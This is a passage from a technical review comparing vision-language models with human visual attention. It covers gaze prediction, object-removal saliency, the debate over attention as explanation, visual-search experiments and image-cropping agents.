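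VLMs match human gaze less closely on screens than on Zhang's photographs. In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) asked nine VLMs for 30 to 50 gaze points on each of 1,980 screenshots and posters, blurred the points, and compared them with the gaze of 62 people. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a correlation with human gaze of 0.22 for the first second of viewing, 0.33 for the first three seconds and 0.41 for all seven. Agreement rose steadily with viewing time for every model except UI-TARS 1.5. Song and colleagues conclude that VLMs predict exploration better than first glances. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, because people can't make 30 fixations in a second, and a model asked for that many points may spread them over the whole screen.

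UI-TARS was built to operate software by clicking and typing, but its correlation with human gaze after seven seconds was only 0.09. Apparently, a model designed to use an interface can't necessarily predict where people look on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly, at 0.14.

In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded where ten people looked in 33 pictures of places with different levels of risk, and asked four VLMs to predict their gaze. A Gemini Pro model did best on three of four measures. GPT-4o's maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the human maps, an NSS of 0.99 and an AUC of 0.81. These figures are rough because the study used so few viewers and pictures. The reversal in Gemini's position suggests that the ranking of models depends heavily on the pictures, the model version, or how researchers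 turn the models' answers into maps.

### Removing objects

The effect of removing an object from a picture can be measured without looking inside a model or asking about gaze. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, did this by comparing descriptions of a picture with descriptions of an edited copy. They used an image generator to remove 1,306 objects, one at a time, from 307 photographs. People and 19 VLMs then guessed in one sentence what was happening in each picture. No person saw more than one version of a photograph.

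A language model converted each description into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. If $u_j$ is the vector for a VLM's description number $j$ of the original and $v_k$ the vector for its description number $k$ of the picture without a certain object, the importance of that object is

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \underset{j,\,k}{\text{average}}\;\cos(u_j, v_k)$$

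Each version has five descriptions, so the score, called counterfactual semantic saliency, averages 25 comparisons. An object scores near zero if the descriptions stay the same without it.

Two groups of five people agreed on the most important object in 73% of the photographs. The VLMs agreed with people in 57% to 65%, and a random choice would have agreed in about a quarter. The researchers compared full rankings of the objects by importance using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.58 between groups of people and 0.37 to 0.51 between the models and people. Ignoring ties, two groups of people ordered a pair of objects the same way 79% of the time, and a model matched people's order 69% to 76% of the time.

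The models' descriptions depended more than human descriptions on large, central and high-contrast objects, and less on whether people were present. GPT-4o's mistake about the van fits this pattern. Models that were more sensitive to size tended to agree less with humans about the most important object (correlation −0.61), though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 models.

One photograph showed a white bird and a fishing rod among other things. Without the rod, people stopped mentioning fishing equipment and described the remaining objects as rubbish. Removing the much larger bird affected the models more than removing the rod did. Without the rod, they often still inferred fishing from what remained, and some described the rod as if it were still there. When removing an object has little effect, the model may therefore have made good use of the surroundings, or it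 may have hallucinated.

The overall gap between people and models remained when the researchers used a different image editor and different language models to compare the sentences. Accidental changes elsewhere in the picture didn't explain the models' greater sensitivity to size.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein then compared removal effects with attention weights in Qwen3-VL-4B. For each object, they took the highest weight it received while the model wrote its description. Ranking objects by this weight gave an average $\tau$ of −0.34 with the ranking by removal effect, so the two rankings agreed on only about a third of object pairs. Two methods that also use how sensitive the output is to the network's internal values did little better, at −0.30 and −0.24.

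This is direct evidence against reading that model's attention map as a list of what its description depends on. The negative sign is puzzling, because high weights on irrelevant patches would explain a correlation near zero, but not higher weights on the *less* important objects. Taking the maximum over a whole description may also pick out brief, isolated peaks. Choosing heads more selectively, as Kang and colleagues did when they used three to locate objects, might work better.

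Removal effects can predict where people look. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole removal procedure and tested whether people look at the objects it scores highest. On 36 pictures that 45 people had described, and on 40 that 6,720 people had viewed freely, these objects held people's gaze about as long as the objects DeepGaze chose, even though only DeepGaze had been trained on eye movements.

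The 36 pictures came in pairs that looked alike but showed different stories. Human fixation maps for the two pictures in a pair had a median correlation of 0.25. DeepGaze's maps hardly changed between them (0.95), while the removal maps had correlations of 0.50 and 0.55, depending on the models used. The removal maps changed with the story more than DeepGaze's maps did, but less than the human maps.

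### From a map to an explanation

The argument over whether attention weights explain an answer began with networks that process text. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that they could often replace a network's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. If two very different sets of weights can produce the same answer, it is hard to see how either set explains it.

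An attention head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose a head attends to 256 visual tokens, each with a value vector of 64 numbers. Keeping the head's output and total weight fixed imposes 64 + 1 = 65 conditions on the 256 weights. That leaves at least 191 independent directions in which the weights could shift slightly without changing the output.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that attention weights can't be set freely in a trained network, because the network computes them with the same learned parameters it uses for everything else. Finding alternative weights for one input doesn't show that a working network would produce them. They also pointed out that people want different things from an explanation, and a plausible account may be enough for some people. Their objection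 weakens the argument from alternative weights, but it doesn't show that the original weights identify what an answer depends on. Showing that requires changing something and observing whether the answer changes.

One way is to block a patch. Before softmax, researchers set the patch's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and shares the rest out among the other tokens. If the patch had weight $w_j$ and value $v_j$, and the head's output was $o$, the output changes by

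$$\Delta o = \frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

A patch with a high attention weight can have a large effect on the output, but it doesn't always. In the earlier worked example, the first patch had a weight of 0.61 and a value of 5, and the output was 3.9. Blocking that patch lowers the output to 2.2. If the patch's value had equalled the average of the others, blocking it would have changed nothing, however high its weight.

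Attention sinks are the clearest practical example of high weights on parts of an image that the model doesn't need. Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA could do without its visual sinks, although they received some of the highest weights in the image. Zhang found that two corners of the picture drew high weights in Qwen and Gemma whatever the picture showed, and set those weights to zero before comparing the maps with gaze. This was reasonable for that comparison, but a reader who sees only the cleaned map can't tell that the model put much of its weight on empty corners.

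The method of removal can also affect the result. Deleting the contribution of a sink whose value is close to zero barely changes the output, but blocking the sink as just described raises every other token's weight and can change the output a good deal. Switching off whole heads, as in the captioning test in *Process then Retrieve*, shows whether those heads matter, but not which part of the picture they used.

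Even a well-designed test on visual tokens may not show which part of the picture a model used. The AllSpark Team's tests showed that a token depends on the image outside its own square. If blocking the token over the left lung changes a diagnosis, the relevant information may have come from a label in the corner that the encoder had mixed into that token.

Changing the pixels avoids this problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a VLM judged a sentence about a photograph before and after an object disappeared from it. One sentence said that a woman was wearing sunglasses and standing next to a roadworks sign. The measure of change was the total variation distance between the probabilities of the possible answers,

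$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - p'(a)|$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to different answers. Erasing the sunglasses gave 0.996. The example is one of several with especially large changes, so it doesn't show how often one object decides an answer, but in this case the answer clearly depended on the sunglasses.

A match with human gaze can't replace such a test, because it isn't evidence of what the VLM used to produce its answer. Maps made without the VLM can match gaze well too. DeepGaze predicts fixations well and has no connection to the VLM, and the average fixation map reached 94% of the human bound without using the content of the picture.

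Attention maps often match human gaze for reasons unrelated to the answer. Photographs tend to show people, and both viewers and attention heads may favour faces, even when the question is about the weather. For example, a model asked whether it is raining could give a high weight to a man with an umbrella, whom viewers also look at, but use the wet road to answer yes. Erasing the umbrella would then leave the answer unchanged. A poor match is equally inconclusive, because people can use the wet road without fixating it.

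Removal can also give misleading scores, especially when several objects support the same answer. Wen, Skaza and colleagues give the example of a birthday party with a cake, candles and party hats. If only the cake is removed, the scene still looks like a birthday party, so the cake gets a low score. The candles and hats may get low scores for the same reason. Removal can also make an irrelevant object seem important. If an editor removes a table beside a fight but leaves its bottles and plates hanging in the air, the description may change because the picture looks strange, even though the table had nothing to do with the fight.

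Removing related objects together would help with both errors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A picture with six objects has $2^6 - 1 = 63$ possible sets to remove, and one with twenty has more than a million. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test, and an attention map may suggest useful candidates even when it is a poor explanation of the answer.

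## Finding a target among distractors

In a photograph, several objects may support the same answer, so it is hard to know which of them a person or a model used. A search experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what distinguishes the target from the other items on the screen. Psychologists have studied human attention this way for decades, and several groups have recently tested vision-language models on the same kind of display.

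### The search experiment

A person looks for a target, such as a red T, among other items called distractors, and presses one key if the target is present and another if it is absent. The researcher varies the number of items, called the set size, and plots average response time against set size. The slope of the resulting line, in milliseconds per item, is the time each extra item adds.

In a feature search, a single feature sets the target apart, as with a red T among black Ts. The slope is close to zero, and researchers say the target "pops out". In a conjunction search, only a combination of features identifies the target. For example, neither color nor shape alone identifies a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Response time in these searches usually rises with the set size.

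The simplest explanation of a rising slope is that people check the items one at a time. If each check takes $s$ milliseconds and everything else takes $t_0$, a person has to check all $N$ items to be sure that the target is absent, but on average only about half of them to find it:

$$RT_{\text{absent}} = t_0 + sN, \qquad RT_{\text{present}} = t_0 + s\,\frac{N+1}{2}$$

The slope should therefore be twice as steep when the target is absent. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) gives the slopes for a conjunction search from a large set of human data that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2010. Each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. The absent slope was therefore 2.8 times as steep, which is more than the formula predicts. Both slopes are far too shallow for people to have fixated every item, because a fixation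 lasts about 300 milliseconds.

A rising slope doesn't prove that people check items one at a time. Suppose the brain processes all the items at once but has a fixed total capacity. With twice as many items, each gets half the capacity and takes twice as long, so response time again rises in a straight line. Even with unlimited capacity there is some cost, because processing times vary and a person who answers "absent" has to wait for the slowest item. If each item's time is random, with an exponential distribution and mean $\tau$, the last of $N$ items finishes on average after

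$$\tau\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Going from 4 items to 32 adds about 2τ to the search time, whereas checking the extra 28 items one by one would add 28τ. Feature searches do show a small increase in search time of this shape, which researchers can easily miss if they fit a straight line to a few set sizes.

### Three accounts of slow search

Treisman's feature integration theory explains slow conjunction searches by the binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which features belong to the same object. Suppose a system represents a display by adding together one vector for each feature it contains. A red circle beside a blue square gives

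$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

and so does a blue circle beside a red square. A separate detector for every combination would remove the ambiguity, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures would need 1,000 detectors instead of 30. Treisman's answer was that attention binds the features of one object at a time. A red item among black ones needs no binding, so it pops out. Treisman also found that people whose attention was occupied sometimes reported combinations that weren't in the display, such as the colour of one letter with the shape of another.

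The theory doesn't easily explain why some conjunction searches are fairly fast. Wolfe's Guided Search keeps Treisman's idea that attention binds features, but adds that people don't choose items at random. In the sixth version, from 2021, five kinds of information combine into a priority map: how much each item stands out, how well its features match the target, what the person has recently searched for, what has been rewarding, and where such things usually appear in a scene. Attention goes to the highest point on the map about 20 times a second. Recognising an item takes more than 150 milliseconds, so several items are being recognised at once. Meanwhile, a quitting signal builds up, and the person answers "absent" when it reaches a threshold, which rises or falls with experience of the task.

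These figures roughly fit the human slopes. Twenty selections a second is one every 50 milliseconds. If half the items have the wrong colour and guidance excludes them all, search time should increase by about 25 milliseconds per item in the display when the target is absent and 12.5 when it is present. The measured increases are 25.7 and 9.2 milliseconds.

In Rosenholtz's account, peripheral vision retains pooled statistics of a crowded area, and searchers use them to judge where the target might be before moving their eyes. If an area with the target has nearly the same statistics as an area with only distractors, searchers can't tell them apart from a distance and have to look closer. In 2012 Rosenholtz and colleagues tested this on five classic searches, including a conjunction search, a T among Ls, and a tilted line among vertical ones. As in the group's crowding experiments, people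 looked directly at scrambled versions of small patches of the displays and tried to sort the patches with a target from those without. The harder the patches from a given search were to sort, the more time each item added to the real search.

The sorting task measures what limits the search without using any search times, so this is stronger evidence than a curve with the right shape. But the correlation comes from only five tasks, and an easy feature search at one end of the range makes a high correlation more likely. In a harder test, Chang and Rosenholtz (2016) made slight changes to classic displays that left the basic features alone but changed how well the statistics distinguished the target. Search became easier or harder as the model predicted but Treisman's theory did not.

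Peripheral discriminability doesn't determine when a person gives up, so Rosenholtz's account needs something like Wolfe's quitting threshold to explain trials with no target. Wolfe's Guided Search now includes limits on how far from the point of gaze people can identify an item. The two accounts mainly disagree about whether binding features together needs attention at all. Rosenholtz's explanation depends on a periphery, which an ordinary VLM doesn't have, and this matters when comparing people with models.

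### Pop-out and binding in models

In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues tested VLMs on visual search, counting and other tasks, and found that the models had more trouble with conjunction searches as the number of objects increased. They attributed this and many other failures to the binding problem. On their account, a model represents a blue circle using reusable parts, "blue" and "circle". This lets it describe combinations it has rarely seen, but it mixes up the parts when many objects share them. Campbell and colleagues suggested that models might need a way to process a picture piece by piece.

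The study had no human search data, and its feature and conjunction searches were not closely matched. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) supplied both in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. The models had to say which quarter of the picture contained the target, so guessing would score 25%. Ninety people, thirty for each of three tasks, saw some of the same pictures for 1.5 or 3 seconds, short enough that slow searches led to errors.

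In one task, the target was a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target also had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time regardless of the number of distractors, and people were right 98% of the time. When all the digits had the same colour, both GPT-4o and people became less accurate as distractors were added. In another task, the target was a circle larger than the rest. GPT-4o located 83% of the largest targets and 43% of the smallest, compared with 96% and 59% for people. The number of circles had no reliable effect on GPT-4o's accuracy for the largest targets. Claude did worse than GPT-4o and was affected by the number of items even in the easiest conditions. Llama did poorly throughout.

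A third task used discs shaded to look like balls lit from one direction. People find a ball lit from below especially easy to spot among balls lit from above, perhaps because light usually comes from overhead. They scored 91% for bottom-lit targets and 81% for top-lit ones, while GPT-4o scored 73% and 55%. This similarity between GPT-4o and people is harder to dismiss than a falling accuracy curve, because the two kinds of display differ only in orientation. The researchers suggest it may come from the photographs in the training data.

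People and GPT-4o made very different errors, which the averages don't show. In the hardest version of the circle task, GPT-4o answered "bottom right" 52% of the time. It found 76% of the targets there, but only 15% of those in the top left. People did worst in the bottom right, probably because the picture often disappeared before they reached that corner. Accuracy can therefore fall with set size either because a searcher runs out of time or because it defaults to one answer.

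This bias also makes the results of a training experiment harder to interpret. Burden and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 1,000 digit displays with fewer than 50 distractors. Averaged over the four quarters of the display, its accuracy on the same task rose from about 57% to 83%. It also improved on displays with 50 to 99 distractors and, to some extent, on a search for a T among Ls, but not when the target was a combination of colour and shape. Before training, GPT-4o chose the top left only 8% of the time and found 30% of the targets there. After training, those figures were 28% and 89%. Some of the gain may therefore come from losing a bias against one corner, which would also raise accuracy on larger displays even if the model's way of searching had not improved.

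The team also trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Llama, the only one of the three models with public weights. They found that information for the colour search was available in earlier layers than information for the conjunction searches. They compare this with the human brain, where early visual areas handle simple features. However, the result can't explain GPT-4o's pop-out, and Llama performed worst of the three at search. Finding information in a layer also doesn't establish that the model uses it.

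### The same displays for 1,250 people and three models

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Human-Like Attention?*. The target was always a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in a version with shadows and perspective. Nine conditions varied the distractors, and set sizes ranged from 4 to 256. The 1,250 participants each did 126 trials online. The three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1 for present or 0 for absent. All three were small Google models from 2025, and none reasoned at length before answering. The results are therefore little evidence about larger models or models that reason at length.

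Largely the same conditions were difficult for people and models. Across the 18 combinations of condition and display type, the rank correlation was 0.82 between human and model error rates, and 0.91 between human response times and model error rates. For both groups, a target with a unique colour was easy to find at every set size, one with a unique shape was somewhat harder, and one that differed in surface texture was harder still.

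Those error rates average the trials with and without a target, which hides the most obvious difference between people and the models. People made fewer errors on trials without a target and, except in the easiest searches, took longer on them. The models tended to give the same answer whatever the picture showed. In the simplest conjunction search, with 256 items, they missed at most 9% of the targets but reported a target in more than half of the displays without one. In the hardest 3D condition, they missed up to 79% of the targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there.

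A strong bias doesn't mean that a model has no information about the target. In signal detection theory, the visibility measure $d'$ can be calculated from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Missing 79% of targets gives $H = 0.21$. If the false-alarm rate was 1%, then $d'$ is −0.81 + 2.33 = 1.52. With that visibility, a neutral cutoff between "present" and "absent" would give about 78% correct answers, but the biased cutoff gives only 60%. The calculation treats the average of three models as one observer, so it is only a rough guide. It does support the researchers' view that the bias arises when the models choose an answer. People also had an advantage here, because they practised first and learned after every trial whether they had been right. The models got no feedback that might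 have corrected their cutoff.

The other major difference concerns two conjunction conditions. In the first, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. The second added blue circles. People found the second condition easier, but the models found it harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignored everything blue and then checked the shapes of the yellow items. Counting the yellow items in a display of 128 supports this:

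| Distractors | Items in display | Yellow items, including the target |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow circles, blue squares, blue circles | 128 | 43 |
| Yellow circles, blue squares | 128 | 65 |
| Yellow circles, blue squares, textured yellow squares | 128 | 85 |

The three conditions rank in the same order by number of yellow items as by difficulty for humans. The mix of three distractor types seems to have affected the models more than the number of items worth checking did.

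The researchers say this happens because the models process the picture in a single pass and can't filter the display first and then examine what is left. That claim may be too strong, because a single pass goes through dozens of layers. Nothing in the design prevents early layers from marking the yellow items and later layers from comparing their shapes, though these three models evidently didn't do this well.

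Resolution could also account for some of the errors. Gemma 3 normally reduces a whole picture to 256 visual tokens, which is one per item at the largest set size. The items were all in the central area, which had only some of those tokens, so several items would have to share one. Colour survives such averaging much better than the corners of a square do, so this alone could make colour searches easy and shape-based searches hard. The effect would resemble crowding, but would be the same all over the picture.

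### Reasoning tokens as response time

A model that answers in one pass takes about the same time for any image of the same size, so its response time isn't a useful measure. Wick instead used the number of reasoning tokens, the text some models generate before they answer. In the main experiment, six model configurations looked for a red T in displays of 4 to 32 letters, without being told to work harder on displays with more letters.

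All the models were perfect at feature search, and the number of tokens they used hardly changed with the number of items. In the conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two frontier models of the time, reached 98%. GPT-5.5 used 4.98 more reasoning tokens for each additional item when the target was present. Across 16 matched conditions, its token counts correlated with human response times at 0.73.

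More letters also mean more small shapes to make out, so Wick blurred the displays to test whether this explained the extra tokens. GPT-5.5 used no fewer tokens on sharp letters than on mildly blurred ones, and its token use rose only with the strongest blur. Resolving the letters therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the tokens used on an ordinary display. A model might still write more about a busier picture because there is more to describe.

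GPT-5.5 had a shallower slope when the target was absent (2.94 tokens per item) than when it was present, the reverse of the human pattern. Claude showed the same reversal, but it used so few tokens that its slopes mean little. Wick suggests that the models use their tokens to confirm a target they have found, and stop early when they conclude there isn't one. Zhang and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that other models share their own models' unusual handling of absent targets.

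The reversal doesn't hold across all of Wick's experiments. When GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, the slope was steeper with the target absent, as in humans: 12.5 tokens per item, against 3.8 with the target present. The ratio of 3.3 is not far from the human ratio of 2.8 for conjunction search. GPT-5.5 may search item by item when colour doesn't help and use some quicker method when it does, but two experiments are not enough to establish that.

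In the same search, Claude used only three or four tokens per trial and got every answer right, even with 32 letters. It must have found the T without writing out any reasoning about individual letters. Two models can solve the same search equally well with completely different effort curves, so the token count measures how much a model deliberates and may not reflect the search itself.

In a third experiment, the two models counted the Ts among Ls when there were one to four Ts. Claude was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 99%. Wick contrasts this with people, who often miss further targets after finding one and lose count of larger numbers. But the experiment didn't include people, and it never used more than four Ts. People usually count up to four items well if the items are easy to tell apart.

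The last experiment used vertical and tilted bars. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than a vertical bar among tilted ones. For both models, the hardest case was confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one, which should be easy for a person. GPT-5.5 was always right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude was right on only 51 of 100 trials when ruling out a tilted bar, compared with 96 of 100 when ruling out a vertical one. The question also changed from "tilted" to "vertical", so the wording could explain some of the difference.

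### Searching photographs

Displays of letters and coloured squares leave out much of what guides people's searches in a kitchen or a street. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* takes its searches from COCO-Search18, a dataset of the eye movements of ten people as they looked for 18 kinds of object, such as a clock or a sink, in 6,202 photographs. For the photographs without the target, the dataset's designers chose scenes where the target would fit, so nobody could answer "absent" just from the type of room.

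For its comparison with two VLMs, that study pooled the fixations from correct searches into maps, ignoring how long each fixation lasted. A model can match these maps without searching anything like a human does.

Models may resemble people more easily in how they use a target's features to guide search. *Feature-Based Language Guidance Facilitates Visual Search in Humans* (Madinei, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) reports that describing the target's features in words beforehand helped both people and a vision-language network with a simulated fovea.

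### What similar curves can show

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models have implicitly learned many of the principles behind human search. Their correlations support something weaker, because a very simple detector can produce the same curves. Suppose it sees every item equally sharply and processes them all at once. Each item gives a noisy signal with a standard deviation of 1, and an average of 0 for a distractor and $d'$ for the target. The detector answers "present" if any signal exceeds a cutoff $c$. Its chance of finding the target among $N$ items is

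$$P(\text{hit}) = 1 - \Phi(c - d')\,\Phi(c)^{N-1}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. More distractors give more chances of a false alarm, so the cutoff has to rise with the set size. If it rises just enough to keep false alarms at 10%, the results are:

| Set size | Cutoff | Hits, distinctive target ($d' = 6$) | Hits, similar target ($d' = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
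| 4 | 1.9 | 100% | 87% |
| 32 | 2.7 | 100% | 65% |
| 256 | 3.3 | 99.6% | 43% |

A distinctive target pops out, while a similar one gets harder to find with every added distractor. The detector produces this pattern without a fovea, shifts of attention or a binding problem. Any system with noisy signals will have more trouble telling similar items apart and will perform worse as their number grows, so people and VLMs could produce matching curves for entirely different reasons.

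Wick's results are another reason for caution about inferring a shared mechanism from matching error curves. GPT-4o's errors rose steeply with set size, as people's do when they see a display only briefly, but the newer models made almost no errors on displays of the same size. The inference would imply that the newer models are less like people simply because they search better.

None of this weakens Rosenholtz's explanation of human search, which rests on a separate measurement of what people can distinguish in the periphery. A similar test for a VLM would first measure how well its visual tokens distinguish small patches that contain the target from those that don't, then check whether this measurement predicts the model's errors across many kinds of search.

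The effect of the target's position is also more informative than the curves. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people started each trial looking at the centre of the screen, and they found targets there faster and more accurately than targets on the left. The models' errors hardly depended on the target's position, as expected of a system that samples the whole picture evenly.

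## Looking again while reasoning

A model that samples a whole picture evenly can still miss what it needs, because the detail is too fine for its samples or because the answer depends on many places at once. People deal with both problems by looking again. A vision-language model can return to an image in four ways, and they bring in very different amounts of new information:

| Way of returning | What arrives | What limits it |
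|---|---|---|
| Attending again to the same tokens | Nothing new about the picture | What the encoder recorded the first time |
| Cropping and enlarging | New tokens for one part, with detail that shrinking had removed | The pixels in the file |
| Running code | Measurements of the pixels, or a processed picture | The pixels, and whether the program is right |
| Moving a camera | Light that no earlier picture recorded | Where the camera can go |

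Attending to an image again gives a model no new measurement of the scene, but it can still be useful. A model that has just worked out where one rope passes under another can draw on different image tokens at its next step. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether this could count as active observation, in which each look depends on what the last one showed.

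Cropping helps most when software has shrunk the picture before encoding. Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide contains a square street sign 40 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide leaves the sign 10 pixels wide, less than one 16-pixel patch, and probably erases any lettering. If the model instead crops a region 1,000 pixels wide around the sign from the original file, the region needs no shrinking and the sign stays 40 pixels wide, or two and a half patches.

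A tighter crop, 250 pixels wide and enlarged to 1,000, would spread the sign over ten patches. Enlarging it adds no detail, because the file has only 40 pixels across the sign, but it may still help, as it did with the stripes on the shoe. Choosing where to crop is the hard part. If the photograph is 3,000 pixels high, a crop of 1,000 by 750 covers a sixteenth of it, so without information about the sign's location, a model may need 16 attempts to find it.

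Code can avoid the encoder. A program that counts separate green regions reads the pixels directly, and its accuracy depends on its rule for which pixels are green. Only a camera can supply information missing from the image file, such as the price on the back of a box. Zhang, Tao and colleagues recall an argument from late-1980s computer vision that some problems, such as working out a shape from its shading, have no unique solution for a passive observer but become solvable when the observer controls the sensor.

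### From guided search to cropping at will

Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*, described a system called SEAL that searches a photograph by cropping it. Its encoder took images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the test photographs averaged 2,246 by 1,582, so an object 100 pixels wide shrank to about 10. The search method, $V^*$, works as follows:

1. A language model receives the shrunken photograph and the question. If it can't answer, it lists the objects it needs to see.
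2. A second model tries to locate the first object. It produces coordinates with a confidence score, and a heat map of places where the object might be.
3. If the confidence is low and the heat map has no clear peak, the program asks this model where such an object would most likely be, and makes a heat map for that place instead.
4. The program cuts the photograph into four equal parts, ranks them by the heat map and repeats the search on each in turn, until it finds the object or the parts become too small.
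5. The program stores a crop of the object and its coordinates with the original photograph and the question. The first model answers from this record.

SEAL scored 75.4% on 191 questions about small details. People scored 99.0%, GPT-4V, the strongest commercial system tested, scored 55.0%, and guessing would have scored 36%. A version of the model trained on the same data but without the search scored 45.0%, so most of the gain came from the search and the crops it supplied. Finding a target took 6 seconds on average.

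Wu and Xie also compared the search with human eye movements. They turned people's fixations into heat maps that gave earlier fixations more weight, then used these maps to rank the parts of the photograph. The program needed 2.5 to 2.7 steps to reach the target with human guidance, 2.8 with its own, and at least 4.2 when it took the parts in a fixed order. Although the first two step counts were similar, people favoured the centre and salient objects, whereas the program's maps covered larger regions where the target might plausibly be.

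SEAL's designers fixed the order of its operations, but by April 2025 a model could choose its own. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning, without a separate vision model. In OpenAI's example of a photographed notebook, o3 rotated the picture because the writing was upside down, then cropped the lower part and rotated that too. After 20 seconds it gave the text as "4th February – finish roadmap".

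The approach scored 95.7% on Wu and Xie's questions. OpenAI also reported that the models could make redundant crops, make basic perceptual mistakes even after a useful crop, and give different results on repeated attempts at the same problem. Both models are no longer available in ChatGPT.

*InSight-o3* (2025) reported that open models still reasoned too weakly to reproduce what o3 did with images, and introduced a harder test that includes intricate maps and complex reports. Later systems mostly tried to avoid unnecessary crops. *CVSearch* (2026) describes a program that starts with the whole picture, enlarges regions proposed by an object detector, and scans the rest only if that fails.

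*PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A VLM decides what to look for and proposes a region, and a separate model outlines the object there so the program can crop tightly around it. If the second model finds nothing, the VLM tries a region that barely overlaps the earlier ones. The larger version of PixelEyes scored 55.2% on a new set of 433 questions about tiny objects, using about two turns per question. Mini-o3, an earlier agent that crops repeatedly, scored 44.3% using about five turns.

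At least one of Mini-o3's crops touched the target in 78.5% of these trials, but its accuracy was 34 points lower. Gong and colleagues call this gap "inattentional blindness", but they count a crop as successful if it contains even one pixel of the target, so a crop of half the photograph could count without making the target much easier to see. Another agent, DeepEyes, answered 39.7% of the questions correctly although its crops touched the target in only 20.8% of trials, so some correct answers must have come from the full picture or from guessing.

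Newer models also need less help with small targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small controls in screenshots of professional software. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. Cropping is only worthwhile when the first view isn't good enough, and models are quickly getting better at finding targets like these from the first view.

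### Cropping as an experiment

A scientist with a limited budget can choose each experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, apply this idea to crops. They assume that the encoder produces a fixed number of tokens, $B$, whatever the size of the region. A crop $d$ with area $A(d)$ then gets a token density of

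$$\rho(d) = \frac{B}{A(d)}$$

and the chance of resolving the target, $\phi(d)$, rises with density until it levels off. If $p_t(x)$ is the current probability that the target is at point $x$, the best crop is the one that maximises

$$J_t(d) = \left(\int_{x \in d} p_t(x)\,dx\right)\phi(d)$$

The first factor is the chance that the crop contains the target, and the second is the chance that the model can make it out. With invented numbers for the street sign, the trade-off looks like this:

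| Crop | Chance it contains the sign | Chance of resolving it | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| A quarter | 80% | 40% | 0.32 |
| A sixteenth | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| A sixty-fourth | 15% | 99% | 0.15 |

The sixteenth is the best choice. If it shows nothing, the next crop should go somewhere else, because the probability that the sign is in that region falls from 50% to about 9%. The chance that the sign was there but unresolved is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance that it is elsewhere is 0.5, so the new probability is 0.05/0.55.

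Liu and colleagues derive this product from expected information gain by assuming that the model learns the answer completely if it resolves the target and learns nothing otherwise. The expected gain is then $J_t(d)$ multiplied by the uncertainty about the answer, and that uncertainty is the same for every crop. The reasoning is similar to that of Najemnik and Geisler's ideal searcher, except that a human fixation also gives some information about places outside the fovea, while a crop gives none about places outside its edges.

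Choosing the best crop one step at a time can fail. A wide view may show where some text is without making it legible, and a random close-up would have enough detail but would probably miss the text. Neither answers the question alone, but the wide view shows where to zoom in next. Liu and colleagues call this an "information cliff" and argue that a model sometimes has to plan more than one crop ahead.

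The working program, FOVEA, is much cruder than the theory and keeps no probability map. When a VLM proposes a crop, FOVEA makes a smaller and a larger version, prompts the VLM three times per version to judge whether it shows enough to answer the question, and keeps the version with the best result. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, average accuracy on five tests was 73.3% without cropping, 75.1% with the model's own crops unchanged, and 77.7% with FOVEA. On very large aerial and satellite images, a version of FOVEA that plans ahead raised accuracy from 45.1% to 54.7%.

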